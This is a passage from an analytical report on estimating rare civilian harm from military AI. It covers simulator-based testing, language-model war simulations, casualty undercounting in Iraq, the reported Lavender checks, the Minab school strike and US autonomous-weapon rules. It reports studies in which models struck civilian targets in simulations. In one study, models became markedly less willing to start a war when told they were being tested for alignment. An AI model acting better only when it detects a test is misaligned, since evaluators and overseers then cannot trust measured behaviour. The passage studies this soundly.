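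For the robot arm, a correlation of 0.72 means that control variates should save about half of the physical trials, but Badithela and colleagues saved about a quarter. Part of the difference arises because their intervals are guaranteed to hold for any number of trials. The usual control-variate interval relies on an estimated variance, which can be too small when there are few trials. In a test that used one simulator to stand in for the real world, they found that the usual intervals could contain the true value less often as the number of simulations grew.

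The last two rows of the table matter most for rare harm. They have the same network, robot and simulator, and differ only in whether the researchers included one starting position. That position was difficult both in reality and in simulation, so including it made the simulator look predictive. Among the three easier positions, simulator results did not predict which trials would go badly. A high correlation can therefore come entirely from the difference between easy and hard cases, and it may disappear among the cases the tester cares about.

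### When no physical trial ends in harm

Luo and colleagues measured averages, such as the typical distance to another car, and say that rare extremes are critical but outside the focus of their work. The correlation takes a simple form for a rare harm that either happens or doesn't. Let p be the real failure rate, q the simulated rate, and c the probability that the same scenario ends in harm in both. Then

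r ≈ c/√(pq).

If the two rates are equal, the correlation r is the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces. An r of 0.9 means that it reproduces nine in ten.

Measuring the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces requires collecting real failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting 30 takes about 300,000 physical trials. If the simulator reproduced 27 of the 30, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share would be 73% to 98%, and the method could save anywhere from 54% to 96% of the trials.

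Even if the correlation were known to be 0.9, estimating a rate of 1 in a million to within 10% would still take 19 million physical trials, instead of 100 million. Reducing that to 1,000 physical trials would require a correlation of about 0.999995.

If no physical trial ends in harm, the physical results are all zero, so they have no variance. The correlation is then zero divided by zero, and a careless calculation gives a failure rate of zero with no error. A valid bound must cover both the real failures that the simulator reproduces and those that it misses. The rate of reproduced failures is at most the simulated failure rate. For missed failures, 3,000 paired trials without one give an upper confidence bound of 1 in 1,000. If the simulated rate is 1 in a million, the total bound is about 1 in 1,000, the same as 3,000 harmless physical trials would give without a simulator.

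Testers can avoid this problem by measuring something that varies from run to run, such as the closest distance to a pedestrian. They can then measure the correlation, which may be high. But they still have to estimate injuries from distances, and in San Francisco the distance had already reached zero when the car began to drag the woman.

Staging the rare event is more promising. Suppose crash records show that another vehicle knocks somebody into a taxi's path once in 10 million miles. Engineers recreate this on a track 60 times with a dummy, varying how it lands to match how people land, and the taxi never drags it. The upper confidence bound on the share of such events that end in dragging is then about 5%, which puts the bound on draggings from this cause at about one in 200 million miles. Showing the same bound on the road would take about 600 million miles without a dragging. The 60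 trials are far less work, but they cover only one cause of harm, and the engineers have to know about it before they can stage it.

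## Language models choosing targets in simulated conflicts

Physical trials could show how far the simulator was off for the cars and robots in the last section, but nobody can stage such a trial for a war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, command six invented countries in a simulated conflict, and counted how often they chose to strike civilians. At least one country chose to do so in 17% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. These figures support a rough comparison between three models in one simulation, but they are not failure rates for any system in use.

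### Six countries and thirty actions

The scenario begins when Oceana launches a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland with missiles, aircraft and landing forces. Paxon, a distant power with close ties to Eastland, puts its forces on alert. Novara and Glacis increase their patrols, and Nemoris tries to mediate. The same language model plays all six countries.

A run lasts 14 turns, each representing one day. On every turn, each country's prompt contains the six national profiles and a summary of events so far. The model replies with up to three actions from a fixed list of 30, plus any number of messages. All six countries act at once, and a language model then writes a short account of the consequences for the next day's prompt.

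Half of the 30 options are non-violent actions such as waiting, opening peace talks or imposing sanctions. The other half are strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets and five that Drinkall calls dual-use, such as a bridge or a power station. The civilian targets are a refugee camp, a school, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential area. Each comes with a line describing the effect, and the line for the refugee camp mentions extensive civilian harm. Because these models choose among labelled targets, they can't harm a civilian by failing to recognise one, as the armed drone in the earlier examples could.

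Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 30 times each. For each model, ten runs were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, with everything else unchanged. The region made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes.

### What each percentage is a share of

The figures of 17% and 67% are shares of 30 runs in which at least one of the six countries chose a civilian target during the 14 turns. Despite their names, the "civilian target rate" and "dual-use target rate" are the average numbers of strikes per run on civilian and dual-use targets. The intervals in the second row below are exact 95% intervals calculated from the number of runs.

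| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a civilian strike | 67% (20 of 30) | 33% (10 of 30) | 17% (5 of 30) |
| 95% interval for that share | 47–83% | 17–53% | 6–35% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Share of turns with a civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Turns 5–9 | 15.3% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
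| Turns 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The choice of demand matters as much here as it did for the drone. Six countries playing 14 turns make 84 decisions per run, so LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes per run average one per 24 decisions, and Gemini-2.5's 0.90 average one per 93. A run with a single commander would presumably have fewer chances to go wrong. Drinkall leaves military strikes out of the quantitative analysis, so the published averages don't show what share of all strikes hit civilians.

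A strike on a dual-use target isn't necessarily unlawful. The laws of war have no dual-use category, and a power station is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Even then, the attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive. The dual-use count therefore shows how often strikes would need close legal review, and it is nearly the same for all three models.

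The simulated non-combatant casualty value is based on a fixed number of deaths that Drinkall assigned to each civilian and dual-use target, not on a simulation of casualties. Each number is the average death toll of three real attacks from 2015 to 2024, chosen for their high death tolls. A hospital, for example, counts as 210 deaths, the average of 471, 100 and 60. Some of the values are uncertain. A refugee camp counts as 86 deaths in one of the paper's tables and 64 in another.

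A model's score is the average value of its strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. LLaMA-3.1 scored 28.4 and Gemini-2.5 scored 17.6. The score depends only on the mix of targets, so a model that struck twice as often with the same mix would score the same. Strikes on airbases and weapons factories have no value, although they can also kill civilians.

### Civilian strikes come in clusters

Across all three models, the share of turns with a civilian strike rose from 2.5% in the first four turns to 25.3% in the last five. The average casualty value per strike also rose, from 16.5 to 27.7. The models may have become less careful as the conversation went on, or the war may have got worse as the countries retaliated. The design can't separate these explanations, because a model's earlier choices produce the situation it faces later. A tester could start new runs with a written history of ten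 days of heavy fighting and see what the model does on its first turn.

The civilian strikes were also concentrated in a minority of runs for two of the models. LLaMA-3.1 made about 104 civilian strikes, all in 20 runs, for an average of 5.2 per affected run. The average was 4.5 for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Gemini-2.5. The models therefore differed mainly in how often a run included a civilian strike, since the number of strikes per affected run was similar.

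If turns were independent, the shares in the table would imply a civilian strike in 99% of LLaMA-3.1's runs, 79% of GPT-4o's and 60% of Gemini-2.5's. The actual figures are much lower, at 67%, 33% and 17%, because the strikes cluster in certain runs. One likely cause is that the prompt repeats earlier events, so a strike on one day can provoke or normalise another the next day.

### What a clean record would show

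If a better model completed 30 runs without choosing a civilian target, the upper confidence bound on its share of runs with a civilian strike would be 9.5%. After 90 such runs, the bound would be 3.3%. For a single region, with ten runs, it would be 26%. Counting each of the 420 turns in the 30 runs as a separate trial would seem to lower the 9.5% bound to 0.7%, but that calculation is invalid because outcomes cluster within runs.

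A short test can miss civilian harm. Gemini-2.5 chose no civilian target in the first four turns of any of its 30 runs, but five of those runs included a civilian strike by the end of the 14 turns.

Larger samples are practical. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs include a civilian strike would take about 250,000 replies from the six countries, though the result would apply only to this scenario, list of actions and set of prompts.

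### The menu and the orders

A model can choose to bomb a hospital only if that strike is on its list of actions. The rate of choosing civilian targets would be zero for every model if the list had none, and might rise if the list had more. Drinkall acknowledges that offering 15 strikes among 30 actions may have encouraged aggression, but didn't test other lists.

As a crude baseline, a player who picked three non-message actions at random from the list every turn would make about 43 civilian strikes per run. LLaMA-3.1 made a twelfth as many and Gemini-2.5 about a fiftieth, so all three models mostly avoided these targets. The study has no human comparison, which Drinkall suggests as future work, so it is unknown whether human officers would avoid them completely.

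In a real command, orders and rules of engagement limit what an officer may attack. In the simulation, only the prompts guide the model's choices. They contain no rules of engagement, and nobody reviews what the model chooses. The prompts name the model as the nation's decision authority and ask it to treat its decisions as if real lives depended on them. Oceana's profile also describes a country that sees military dominance as the clearest path to security.

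*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models on the rules themselves, with 519 questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. A model could answer such questions well and still pick a hospital from a target list on turn 12. Repeating Drinkall's runs with written rules of engagement added to the prompts would show how much the rules reduce the rate of such choices.

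The wording of a prompt can have a large effect on a model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt set five features of the war, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to either low or high. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then did so again with an extra sentence saying that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The extra sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3 and made every model less willing to start a war.

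The sentence also changed which factor affected the ratings most. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 of them when it was included. After adjusting for the narrower range of ratings, Chupilkin found that this shift happened mainly because success and domestic support mattered less. The average weight on civilian victims barely changed, and the data are compatible with no change.

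This is a problem for any test of how models treat civilians, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in use. The experiment used one unusually blunt sentence and only a low-or-high description of each war, so subtler hints may matter less. It is still good evidence that a rate measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

Tests can vary the circumstances of a conflict as well as the wording of the prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives a model the same strategic prompt in four languages and in three positions: losing badly, level and far ahead. Launching a nuclear weapon is the only way to win when the model is losing badly, and is unnecessary when it is far ahead. A similar comparison would show whether the strikes on civilians in Drinkall's study depend on a country losing the war.

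### Is the comparison between models sound?

Drinkall doesn't claim to predict what these models would do in a real war, but argues that differences in their choices reflect differences between the models, because all three faced the same scenario, list and prompts. On this view, it matters little that the list inflates the rates, as long as it does so for all three models.

The defence holds for this set-up, though the sample supports only part of the ranking. LLaMA-3.1 had civilian strikes in significantly more runs than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5, but the difference between those two could easily be chance.

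It is less useful for choosing which model to use, because prompts don't affect all models equally. In Chupilkin's experiment, the extra sentence lowered the average rating by 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Without the sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was more willing than the average model, at 26.8, but with it the model was almost completely unwilling, at 0.06. The ranking of models can therefore change with the prompt. A buyer would need to compare models using the military's planned prompts, rules and kinds of target.

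### Newer models

OpenAI, Google and Meta have replaced the models that Drinkall tested. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the simulation with the newer models, so it isn't known whether these rates have changed, and the closest evidence comes from studies that measured something else.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The models wrote their own plans, so the objection to making models choose from a list doesn't apply. Military lawyers turned the relevant law into checklists, and three language models used them to judge each plan. The compliance score is the share of opportunities to break a legal constraint where the model's plan respected the constraint.

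| Model | Compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Three small models for laptops | 31.0–38.5% | 0.7–1.5% |

The best models still broke the rules in 8% to 15% of these opportunities. This range is a share of legal constraints, while Drinkall's 17% to 67% is a share of 14-day wars, so the lower figures don't show an improvement. Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest of the six large models, and its predecessor did worst of Drinkall's three, but that is weak evidence that the ranking carries over.

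One problem with the scores is that all three judges were also among the nine models tested, so each helped score its own plans. The scenarios also deliberately include dilemmas such as human shields, which are far more common in the test than they would be in a random sample of military decisions. The scores have gaps as well, because the three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict but none from the former Soviet region.

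Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, compared with 27% for attacks on protected sites and 19% for indiscriminate attacks on civilians. Drinkall's count of civilian targets would not include a plan to bomb a legitimate target with disproportionate force.

Li and colleagues also found that compressing a small model to run faster on limited hardware made it much less compliant. One model's score fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Evaluators who tested only the full version would therefore learn little about the compressed one that a field unit might carry.

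They report that letting models reason at length reduced violations, which suggests that Drinkall's 30-word limit on reasoning may have raised the violation rates. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, so the effect of the limit is uncertain.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through simulated nuclear crises. The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). This widely reported figure doesn't measure launches or civilian deaths. The models chose from a list of 30 steps, at least three of which were nuclear threats. According to Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations*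 (2026), the results can't be extrapolated to the real world because the simulated governments often faced a first strike or annihilation.

Combat agents trained by reinforcement learning provide even less data for comparison. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) rewards its agents for defeating the enemy, occupying urban areas and preserving their own forces. None of these goals rewards an agent for sparing bystanders. No one seems to have published a civilian-harm rate for such agents, and measuring one would require a simulation that includes civilians.

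### From a recommendation to a strike

All these studies measure what a model chooses or recommends. If people review its recommendations, the rate of harm also depends on how many bad ones they approve. Suppose a model recommends a civilian target once in 1,000 engagements. If reviewers reject nine out of ten of those recommendations, the rate of strikes on civilian targets falls to 1 in 10,000 engagements, but if they approve nearly all of them, it stays close to 1 in 1,000.

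In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that testers should evaluate the model together with its operators, its data, the chain of command and the pace of work. Tests of a model alone don't show how much tired or hurried people defer to it. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to check a target from a list of 37,000. A trial could measure how often officers approve civilian sites as targets by mixing known civilian sites into practice recommendations and giving officers the same 20 seconds.

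## Counting civilian harm from air strikes

In a practice exercise, testers can count how often officers mistakenly approve a known civilian site, but after a real air strike, the air force may never learn who was in the building. In Iraq, the US-led coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in one strike in 157, while two reporters who went house to house found them in one strike in five. Any claim that a learned system harms fewer civilians than people do depends on which figure is closer to the truth.

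### 103 strikes in northern Iraq

The coalition fighting Islamic State (ISIS) recorded civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, according to Democracy Now! (2017). Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal checked that record for *The Uncounted* (2017), an investigation in the New York Times Magazine. They visited nearly 150 bombing sites between April 2016 and June 2017, according to Common Dreams (2017). They calculated the share of strikes that killed civilians from a systematic sample of 103 strikes in three areas, including downtown Qayyarah and the town of Shura.

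*Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an Airwars interview, describes how the reporters investigated the air strikes. They went street by street and compared satellite images from before and after the strikes to make sure they missed no ruins. They left out buildings destroyed in other ways, such as ISIS members' houses that people had demolished in revenge. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, dug through rubble for bomb fragments and signs that ISIS had used the buildings, and checked every reported death with health officials, security forces or local administrators.

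The 103 strikes had killed 75 civilians, and the coalition had acknowledged none of those deaths. Iraqi aircraft were bombing too, so some of the strikes may have been theirs. But the rate was also about one in five among strikes the reporters could identify as the coalition's, and 21 of the deaths came from strikes within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike.

One in five of the 103 strikes is about 21, which gives an exact 95% interval of 13% to 30%. Even 13% is twenty times the acknowledged rate. The interval covers only sampling error, and the reporters did not sample strikes at random from the whole campaign. They think their choice of areas made the rate too low. The sample left out West Mosul and ended before December 2016, when a rule change let more commanders call in strikes. The coalition had unusually good informants in the region, and civilians had mostly left Shura before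 the bombing. The families of ISIS members had fled or were in camps, so the count omits their children who were killed.

One in five may also be too high for the campaign as a whole, because Khan and Gopal found strikes by looking for ruined buildings in towns. The coalition's 14,000 strikes presumably include many on vehicles and fighting positions in open country, where there are fewer civilians.

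The widely quoted "31 times" divides the rate of strikes found to have killed civilians in three areas by the coalition's acknowledged rate for all of Iraq. Khan also made a more local comparison. The coalition had logged about 450 strikes near Qayyarah and acknowledged two reports of civilian deaths there, one of which it later changed to an injury. That leaves one acknowledged report of deaths in about 450 strikes, so the gap between the found and acknowledged rates may be wider locally than in the national comparison.

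The coalition answered the reporters' questions for about a year, and the reporters checked coordinates from their sample against its logs. More than a month before publication, they sent the coalition names, photographs and witnesses' contact details for every allegation within 360 metres of a logged strike. The coalition did not respond to any of these allegations, deny the findings or give evidence against them, and three weeks after publication it had still not commented publicly.

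### Harm that the record leaves out

A strike that kills civilians can be recorded as a success. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the neighbouring houses of Basim Razzo and his brother, killing Razzo's wife and daughter, his brother and his nephew. It had watched the site with drones and classified it as an ISIS headquarters. The footage showed no women or children, but under ISIS many women rarely left home. The coalition then posted a video of the attack online, describing it as the destruction of a car bomb factory. It eventually admitted the mistake, but most survivors do not have fluent English, Western contacts or a case carefully documented from the start, as Razzo did.

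Let p be the true share of strikes that kill civilians, and d the probability that the record includes such a strike. If the record contains no false reports, then

recorded rate = d × p.

If one in five strikes killed civilians throughout the campaign, about 2,800 of the 14,000 did. The coalition acknowledged 89 of them, so d would be about 3%. The survey also allows a direct estimate for its three areas, where the coalition had acknowledged none of about 21 harmful strikes. The upper confidence bound on d there is 13%, assuming that coalition aircraft carried out all of those strikes.

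If only a small fraction d of harmful strikes is recorded, a clean record is very weak evidence of safety, because the upper bound on the true rate of harm over n strikes rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). If d is 3.2%, a thousand strikes with no recorded harm are compatible with a true rate as high as 9%, compared with 0.3% if every harmful strike were recorded.

False reports raise the recorded rate. If f is the probability that observers wrongly record a harmless strike as harmful, the recorded rate becomes dp + f(1 − p). For a system that harms civilians once in 1,000 strikes, a false-report probability of only 1% would make the recorded rate about eleven times the true rate. False reports can't easily explain the Iraqi gap, though. If the coalition's figure were right, Khan and Gopal would have had to record invented deaths at almost a fifth of the harmless sites, with local officials confirming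 them.

The value of d also varies with the kind of strike. Journalists are more likely to cover a destroyed school than a single death in a remote house. Official records therefore tend to contain too few events and overstate the average number of deaths per event.

Undercounting civilian deaths weakens the plan of deploying a system cautiously and learning from its mistakes. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, argues that some failures can be discovered only in use, such as a drone misreading a regional clothing pattern from one particular angle, and that armies should report and analyse these failures so that they don't recur. The idea is sound, but if an army finds out about only 3% of such deaths, more than 30 would occur on average before it could report the first one.

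### The reported check of Lavender

Testers can check a sample of a system's outputs instead of waiting for strikes. The Israeli military reportedly did this in Gaza with Lavender, a tool that scores residents by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The claim comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose reporter spoke to six intelligence officers, according to Common Dreams. In a passage that iSideWith reproduces, +972 says intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that 90% were correctly identified as affiliated with Hamas. It says the army approved sweeping use of the tool about two weeks into the war.

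If the sample was 300 people with 30 errors, the exact 95% interval for the error rate is about 7% to 14%. On Lavender's reported list of 37,000 people, that would mean 2,500 to 5,200 were wrongly marked.

The interval is valid only if the checkers' answers were correct. The checkers were intelligence staff who presumably relied on the same sort of surveillance as Lavender. Based on a presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer, Human Rights Watch (2024) describes how Lavender was probably trained. The program learns from data on people the military already suspects and on a large unlabelled population, and looks for others who resemble the suspects. Sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones might raise a person's score. A checker who also takes a shared chat group as a sign of membership will confirm the program's mistake. If the checkers noticed only half of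 the wrong identifications and never rejected a right one, the true error rate would be 20%, with an interval of 14% to 28%.

Even a perfect check measures the error rate only at the score threshold in use when the staff drew the sample, and officers reportedly set that threshold themselves. Suppose the software is wrong about 10% of the 10,000 people with the highest scores and 30% of the next 10,000. Lowering the threshold to include both groups would double the list and raise the error rate from 10% to 20%, without any change to the software.

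"Affiliated with Hamas" may also be the wrong criterion for identifying lawful targets. In its published reply to the Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) describes lawful targets as members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who directly participate in hostilities. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry could count as affiliated and still be a civilian.

The same reply denies that the military uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether somebody is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and says that analysts must verify each target independently. This is hard to reconcile with the presentation that Human Rights Watch cites, in which the officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military first used in Gaza in 2021. Human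 Rights Watch believes that this tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The 90% figure has much weaker support. It rests on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the sample, the checkers' instructions or the individual results. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reporting without access to the systems.

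### From a wrong name to a death

An identification error doesn't always lead to a civilian death, because the army may never attack the person it has wrongly marked. Civilians can also die when the target is correctly identified. +972's reporter told Democracy Now! that a second system tracked marked people so that the military could strike them at home at night, and that whole families died as a result.

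Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army carries out 1,000 strikes on marked people, that 100 of those people are civilians marked by mistake, and that half of the other 900 strikes also kill the target's civilian relatives. Civilians then die in 100 + 450 = 550 strikes. Halving the identification error from 10% to 5% would reduce this only to 50 + 475 = 525. A test that measured only identification would show a large improvement, but the number of strikes that kill civilians would fall by less than 5%.

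Lavender also reportedly only recommends people for attack, and officers decide whether to strike. According to the +972 extract in Longreads (2024), officers spent 20 seconds on this review, mainly to confirm that the person was male. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake but hardly any of the wrongly marked men, so the error rate after review would stay close to Lavender's own.

The difference between systems that advise and systems that attack may matter less in future. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that, under revised US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026, a human initiates actions in current systems. The doctrine also envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. An error rate measured with an officer making every decision would not apply to those systems.

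### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Nine months later, the Pentagon had still not published its findings, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had told the House of Representatives in May that the impact was linked to an American attack, but the US government had not accepted responsibility. In October, the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

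The United Nations has reached the fullest official conclusion so far. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission examined the Minab strike and one in Lamerd the same day that killed 22 people.

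Sources disagree on the number of deaths. ABC Color lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker, 156 in all. Iranian authorities settled on 168 dead and at least 95 wounded, according to Tehran Times' *Minab hosts Women's Day rally commemorating Shajareh Tayyebeh School victims*. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gave 182 dead, 168 of them students and 14 teachers, probably mistaking the total of 168 for the number of students. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who said that nobody had independently confirmed the Iranian figures. Accounts also disagree on whether there were two strikes or three. The uncertainty is still far smaller than in Iraq, where the official record omitted the harmful strikes altogether.

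The known details of AI's part come from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon investigation, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as military when staff loaded it into Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day.

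The officials say that Maven cut hours of work on the target lists to minutes, and that some staff relied on it too much, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence. They don't know why staff expected this. They also blame the rush to prepare an attack that hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and cuts that reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

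The evidence points to a wrong database entry and, somewhat less firmly, to excessive trust in the software that processed it. Nobody has shown that a learned model misclassified the school or that software selected it as a target. It is also unknown whether staff working more slowly without Maven would have caught the error, which human analysts had left uncorrected for years.

The Minab case has the same labelling problem as the Lavender check. The simulated commanders in Drinkall's study had accurate descriptions of their targets, but a tester who had compared Maven's recommendations with the main targeting database would have marked the school as a correct target. Finding the error required evidence from outside that database, such as the satellite images or the analyst's note. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with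 it says it has already caught some anomalies.

### A few strikes can cause most of the deaths

A failure rate counts Minab as one event, the same as a strike that kills one person. Adding a strike with 156 deaths to Khan and Gopal's sample would raise the share of strikes that killed civilians only from 20% to 21%, but it would triple the average number of deaths per strike, from 0.73 to 2.2.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because rare, very large values contribute much of the total. Suppose that of 1,000 strikes, 200 kill two civilians each, two kill 300 each, and the others kill none. The two largest strikes account for 600 of the 1,000 deaths. An investigator who examines 100 of the strikes at random has an 81% chance of missing both, and would then estimate about 0.4 deaths per strike when the true average is 1. If the sample includes one of them, the estimate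 rises to about 3.4. An investigator who misses both sees nothing unusual in the data, as happens when importance sampling draws no samples from a failure region.

Planners can partly make up for this by giving more attention to targets where a mistake would be worst. A list of 1,000 buildings might include 990 that would each hold five civilians if the military label were wrong, and ten that would each hold 400, about as many as the 403 pupils at the Minab school. Carefully reviewing those ten would cover 45% of the possible deaths while checking only 1% of the list. But planners would have to estimate how many people would be inside without trusting the label, which again means using imagery or other independent evidence.

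### What a machine would have to beat

Some people argue that a learned weapon need only do better than a human, and draft US legislation contains a standard of this kind. The same machine would meet that standard under one of the two Iraqi rates and fail it under the other.

| Human baseline | Strikes without harm needed to show the machine is no worse | A machine that kills civilians in 1 strike in 50 |
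|---|---|---|
| 1 in 157 (acknowledged by the coalition) | 469 | three times worse than people |
| 1 in 5 (ground survey) | 14 | ten times better than people |

Both test lengths assume that investigators detect every harmful strike by the machine. If they monitor the machine more closely than they monitored human crews, a safer machine can look more dangerous. Suppose human crews kill civilians in 1 strike in 100 and the record includes 5% of these cases, while the machine does so in 1 in 500 and the record includes half. The recorded rates are then 1 in 2,000 for the crews and 1 in 1,000 for the machine, so the machine looks twice as dangerous although it kills civilians in one-fifth as many strikes. Closer scrutiny of the crews would bias the comparison in the machine's favor.

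The causes of human error are somewhat better known than its frequency. Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, reported in 2018 that misidentification caused about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a helicopter crew trying to prevent an expected attack struck a convoy carrying women and children. Lewis's figure is good evidence that a human at the trigger is not a sufficient safeguard, but it is a share of known casualties, not a failure rate per strike. A machine that never misidentified anyone but otherwise fought in the same way would still cause about half of these casualties.

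Khan later obtained 1,300 US military assessments of civilian casualties. She attributed the failures mostly to flawed intelligence, confirmation bias and misidentification, according to the research project Intimacies of Remote Warfare. A learned system that takes its targets from the same intelligence would inherit its flaws.

The amount of civilian harm people cause also changes with the rules they work under. Lewis found that new procedures in Afghanistan from 2009, including closer study of normal civilian life before an attack, reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the mission. In East Mosul, Gopal saw many more civilian deaths within 15 days of the December 2016 rule change. A fair comparison of people and machines would therefore need both to work under the same rules, in similar places and with the same quality of intelligence. Investigators would have to visit a random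 sample of each group's strikes, including those with no reported harm. Khan and Gopal's investigation took 18 months, and they could survey the strikes only after Iraqi forces had retaken the towns.

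## What approval rules require and what a test programme can certify

Officials have to approve a new weapon before it has been used in any strikes, so they can't survey past strikes as Khan and Gopal did. In the United States, the rules set no maximum rate of civilian harm. They require realistic testing but let officials decide how much is enough. If a guided munition causes no harm in 600 live trials, the results support an upper limit of about 1 in 200 on its rate of harm. Any lower limit depends on assumptions about the simulator, the safeguards or the enemy.

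### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before operational use.

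The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The standard of testing must match the possible consequences of an "unintended engagement", and designers must reduce the probability of such engagements to "acceptable levels". The directive does not quantify any of these phrases. It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but contains no threshold. It also requires safety engineering under Military Standard 882E, a general Pentagon standard that sorts hazards by severity and probability, but the directive does not specify which hazards would rule a weapon out.

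A maximum rate would also need a definition of what to count. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This definition excludes some civilian harm. If a commander lawfully accepts that a strike will probably kill two bystanders, their deaths do not make the engagement unintended. A strike on a school that a database lists as a barracks might not count either, because the commander meant to hit that building. A weapon could therefore have very few unintended engagements and still harm civilians often.

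Some weapons don't need the senior review. These include weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles and drones. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons could operate autonomously and have an operator in charge only because military policy requires it. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly recognise and track targets themselves, but a person must make the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Removing that person would require the senior review and new tests.

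### The Coons-Reed bill

In June 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would turn much of the directive into law. Like the directive, the bill requires realistic testing to a standard that matches the consequences of failure. It sorts autonomous weapons into those that pose "little to no risk" to human life if they fail and those that pose a moderate to high risk, but gives no rate that separates the two.

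One exception covers weapons without continuous human monitoring. The defence secretary must complete the ordinary review and judge the weapon "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary then notifies the congressional defence committees, and the exception takes effect if none of them objects within 30 days.

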